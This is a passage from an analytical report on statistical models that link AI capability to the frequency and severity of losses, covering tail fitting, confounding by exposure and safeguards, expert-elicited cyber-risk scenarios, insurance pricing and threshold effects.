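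Data from the middle of the range would help, but slowly. At 140 the exponential curve gives a scale of $2 million and the straight line $2.5 million. Even if analysts knew the scale exactly at both ends, they would need about 470 severe losses from AI models near 140 to tell the two curves apart with 80 per cent power. At Epoch AI's estimated pace of 16.6 points a year, the best AI models would cross from 150 to 170 in about 14 months. (Because no measure of capability has a proven interval scale, the straight line and the exponential are also equally arbitrary starting points.)

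Uncertainty about the shape is far larger. A shape of 0.5 estimated from 50 losses has a standard error of about 0.21 (see the section on incident records). The table shows how the forecast at index 150 changes when the shape is one standard error higher or lower. It also adjusts the scale, because a fit that overestimates the shape usually underestimates the scale.

| Shape ξ | Scale | Annual chance of a loss over $1 billion above the threshold |
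|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | $4.6 million | 0.001% |
| 0.50 | $4.0 million | 0.13% |
| 0.71 | $3.5 million | 1.1% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 1,000, while the choice of curve makes a difference of a factor of five. An analyst with 50 losses would therefore learn little about billion-dollar incidents even if the relation between capability and scale were known exactly. Letting the shape depend on capability adds more uncertainty. With 25 losses at index 130 and 25 at 150, the estimated change in shape has a standard error of 0.42.

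Records from other industries could narrow the range a little. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence* (Ballesteros Gómez, Garrido-Merchán and Pérez-Velasco, 2026) cites shape parameters of 0.3 to 1.5 for banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed computer systems. Treating 0.3 to 1.5 as a 95 per cent range for AI losses and combining it with the 50 losses would reduce the standard error only from 0.21 to 0.17. The upper part of the banks' range is alarming because a GPD with a shape of 1 or more has an infinite mean.

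Frequency and severity may also rise together for reasons other than capability. A new method of bypassing safeguards, for example, could cause more incidents and worse ones in the same year. Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues simulated bank losses with this kind of dependence and crises that last several years. A standard model that treated frequency and severity as independent underestimated the average loss in the worst one in every 20,000 years by about 40 per cent. The simulation shows how large the error from ignoring such dependence can be, but not whether AI losses have it. In the equations above, C accounts for the dependence that comes from capability, and the model would need an unobserved yearly factor to account for the rest.

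### Confounding, safeguards and new uses

If the model omits exposure, even the sign of the capability coefficient can be wrong. In a hypothetical record, incidents grow by 50 per cent a year, use of AI quadruples, and the average index value rises by 15 points.

| What the analyst allows for | Estimated change in incidents per index point |
|---|---|
| Capability only | +2.7% |
| Capability and usage | −6.3% |
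| Also a reporting rate that doubles each year | −10.6% |
| Also a reporting rate that halves each year | −1.9% |

The first row describes the same world as the others, but a reader who took it as the effect of capability would conclude that better AI models are more dangerous per use. These growth rates are fairly close to the actual ones behind the falling ratio of incidents to usage. Either change in the reporting rate is possible, since media attention to AI failures may grow or fade.

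Safeguards create a different problem, because companies apply them in response to capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, and initially restricted who could use it. Such a model would have few recorded incidents because few people had access. Even if exposure were measured correctly, the incident rate would depend on the precautions as well as the capability.

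Suppose the incident rate per task would double between index 150 and 170 without new safeguards, but companies add safeguards that prevent 60 per cent of incidents. The recorded rate then falls by 20 per cent. This lower rate is a fair forecast for the next AI model with similar safeguards, but it is too low by a factor of 2.5 for an openly released model of the same capability if users remove its safeguards. The analyst therefore needs a separate measure of safeguards and data on enough AI models that combine high capability with weak protection, which companies try not to release.

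New uses can change severity even when the AI model stays the same. If a company first uses an agent to draft refunds and later lets it pay them, the possible loss rises but the index value does not. Exposure counted in tasks would not reflect this, so E may have to be measured separately for each type of use, and each type given its own threshold and scale. Dividing 50 severe losses among five types of use leaves ten for each, and if each type also has its own shape parameter, the standard error of that parameter rises to 0.47.

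These difficulties are a reason to start with one narrow type of incident inside one company, such as unauthorised payments by its agents. The company would know the exposure, the permissions and the cost of each failure, and could compare several AI models doing the same work. The results might not apply elsewhere, but the study would measure b and d instead of assuming them.

### Building the risk from scenarios

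The research organisation SaferAI links capability to harm without waiting for a loss record. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a risk into the frequency of attempts, the probability that a sequence of events succeeds, and the resulting harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack:

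expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

P(success) is the product of the probabilities of the necessary steps, such as gaining access and moving through the network. Estimators give each quantity a value and a range, assuming attackers have an AI model that can solve a stated benchmark task. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together.

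Risk might rise faster than any single ability because the chances of success at each step multiply. If an attack has five steps with a 60 per cent chance each, it succeeds 8 per cent of the time. Raising each chance to 75 per cent triples the success rate, to 24 per cent. But if one step almost always fails, progress on the other four hardly matters until AI can help with that one. A smooth exponential in C would describe the first attack fairly well but the second very badly.

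SaferAI's method also avoids assuming equal steps of capability, because estimators judge each benchmark level separately, but its results therefore depend entirely on judgement. Nine security experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert. A language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. Where the human experts and the model assessed the same scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons.

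With the AI of late 2025, estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The falls in the other two may be partly an artefact, because the language model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They left out improvements in defence, and they acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to an increase in any of the risk factors. SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that some experts doubted whether the benchmark task they were given was relevant to the step they were estimating. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), suggests developing realistic tests for each step to reduce reliance on judgement.

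The output is a distribution of what experts believe about average annual damage, not a forecast of the worst year. A wide range therefore means that the experts are unsure of the average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tail of damage separately, as the GPD does in the capability model. Expert estimates could supply a starting range for b, which analysts could update as incidents accumulate.

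*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses on catastrophes that have never happened. It uses a compound Poisson model, in which events arrive at random and each causes a random loss, and bases the model's inputs on invented scenarios. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. In its 2024 terrorism survey, the US government similarly asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb with radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta.

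The scenarios are meant to counter what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst possible. A GPD fitted to past losses can extrapolate beyond the record, but only by continuing the record's pattern. But the least certain scenario may dominate the total. Suppose there are three invented scenarios: a $2 billion loss with a 1 in 50 chance each year, a $20 billion loss with a 1 in 200 chance, and a $200 billion loss with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected annual loss is $340 million, of which $200 million comes from the rarest scenario. If that scenario's true probability is 3 in 1,000, the total is $740 million, and decades without such a loss would not show which figure was right.

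### Pricing each system by its test results

Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can rely on past losses when AI changes within months. They propose pricing each system from current tests:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

Performance tests estimate the probability of failure, attempts to break the system indicate how severe a failure could be, and the volume of AI use measures exposure. For an agent that performs 1 million tasks a year, with one costly failure per 100,000 tasks and an average loss of $20,000 per failure, the expected annual loss is $200,000. Adjustments then account for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses together.

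This method accounts for safeguards better than a general capability index does, because testers examine the system with its safeguards in place. It works best for ordinary failures. If the agent passes 10,000 independent tests without a costly failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a year and an expected loss of $6 million. Attempts to break a system can prove that a failure is possible, but they cannot establish an upper limit on severity, because a failure that testers did not find may still happen. The 2021 heatwave similarly exceeded a limit that had fitted 70 years of data.

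Insurers may also exclude the losses that a severity model indexed to capability would most need to explain. Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses from failures of the underlying AI model, which many customers share. A premium that leaves out those losses can be right for the insurer and still be a poor measure of the total risk to society.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing a loss distribution from a similar process without AI. For a warehouse robot, an analyst could start with the record of older machines, then add a small probability ε of an extreme failure drawn from a GPD. Experts first guess ε and the GPD's shape, then gradually replace their guesses with estimates from data. Replacing them would be slow for rare failures. If ε is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent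 chance of seeing no extreme failure in 1,000 independent runs, and a single failure would give almost no information about the shape.

### If the tail changes abruptly

In all the curves so far, risk changes gradually with capability. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, instead considers a system that causes no loss while some parameter stays below a critical value, and jumps to a harmful state above it. The parameter might be computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks. Perrier does not settle on one and presents no data.

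Perrier argues that such a jump produces a heavy, Pareto-like tail, but the argument combines two cases. If losses are largest just above the critical value and shrink beyond it, a power-law tail does follow, but it is hard to see why a system further into the dangerous range would do less damage. If losses instead grow as a power of the distance above the critical value, the tail is heavy only if the parameter itself has a heavy-tailed distribution. A normally distributed parameter would give a lighter tail, even though losses would still start suddenly at the threshold.

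Failures that become possible suddenly at some capability level are still a serious problem for a capability model. Five hundred incidents with AI models scoring between 130 and 150 would provide no information about a kind of failure that first becomes possible at 160. The fitted curve would still give a probability for losses at 170, but its confidence interval would not account for that failure. Testing whether each new AI model can complete the step that previously blocked an attack could reveal such a change before any loss occurred, provided that someone had already thought of the attack.
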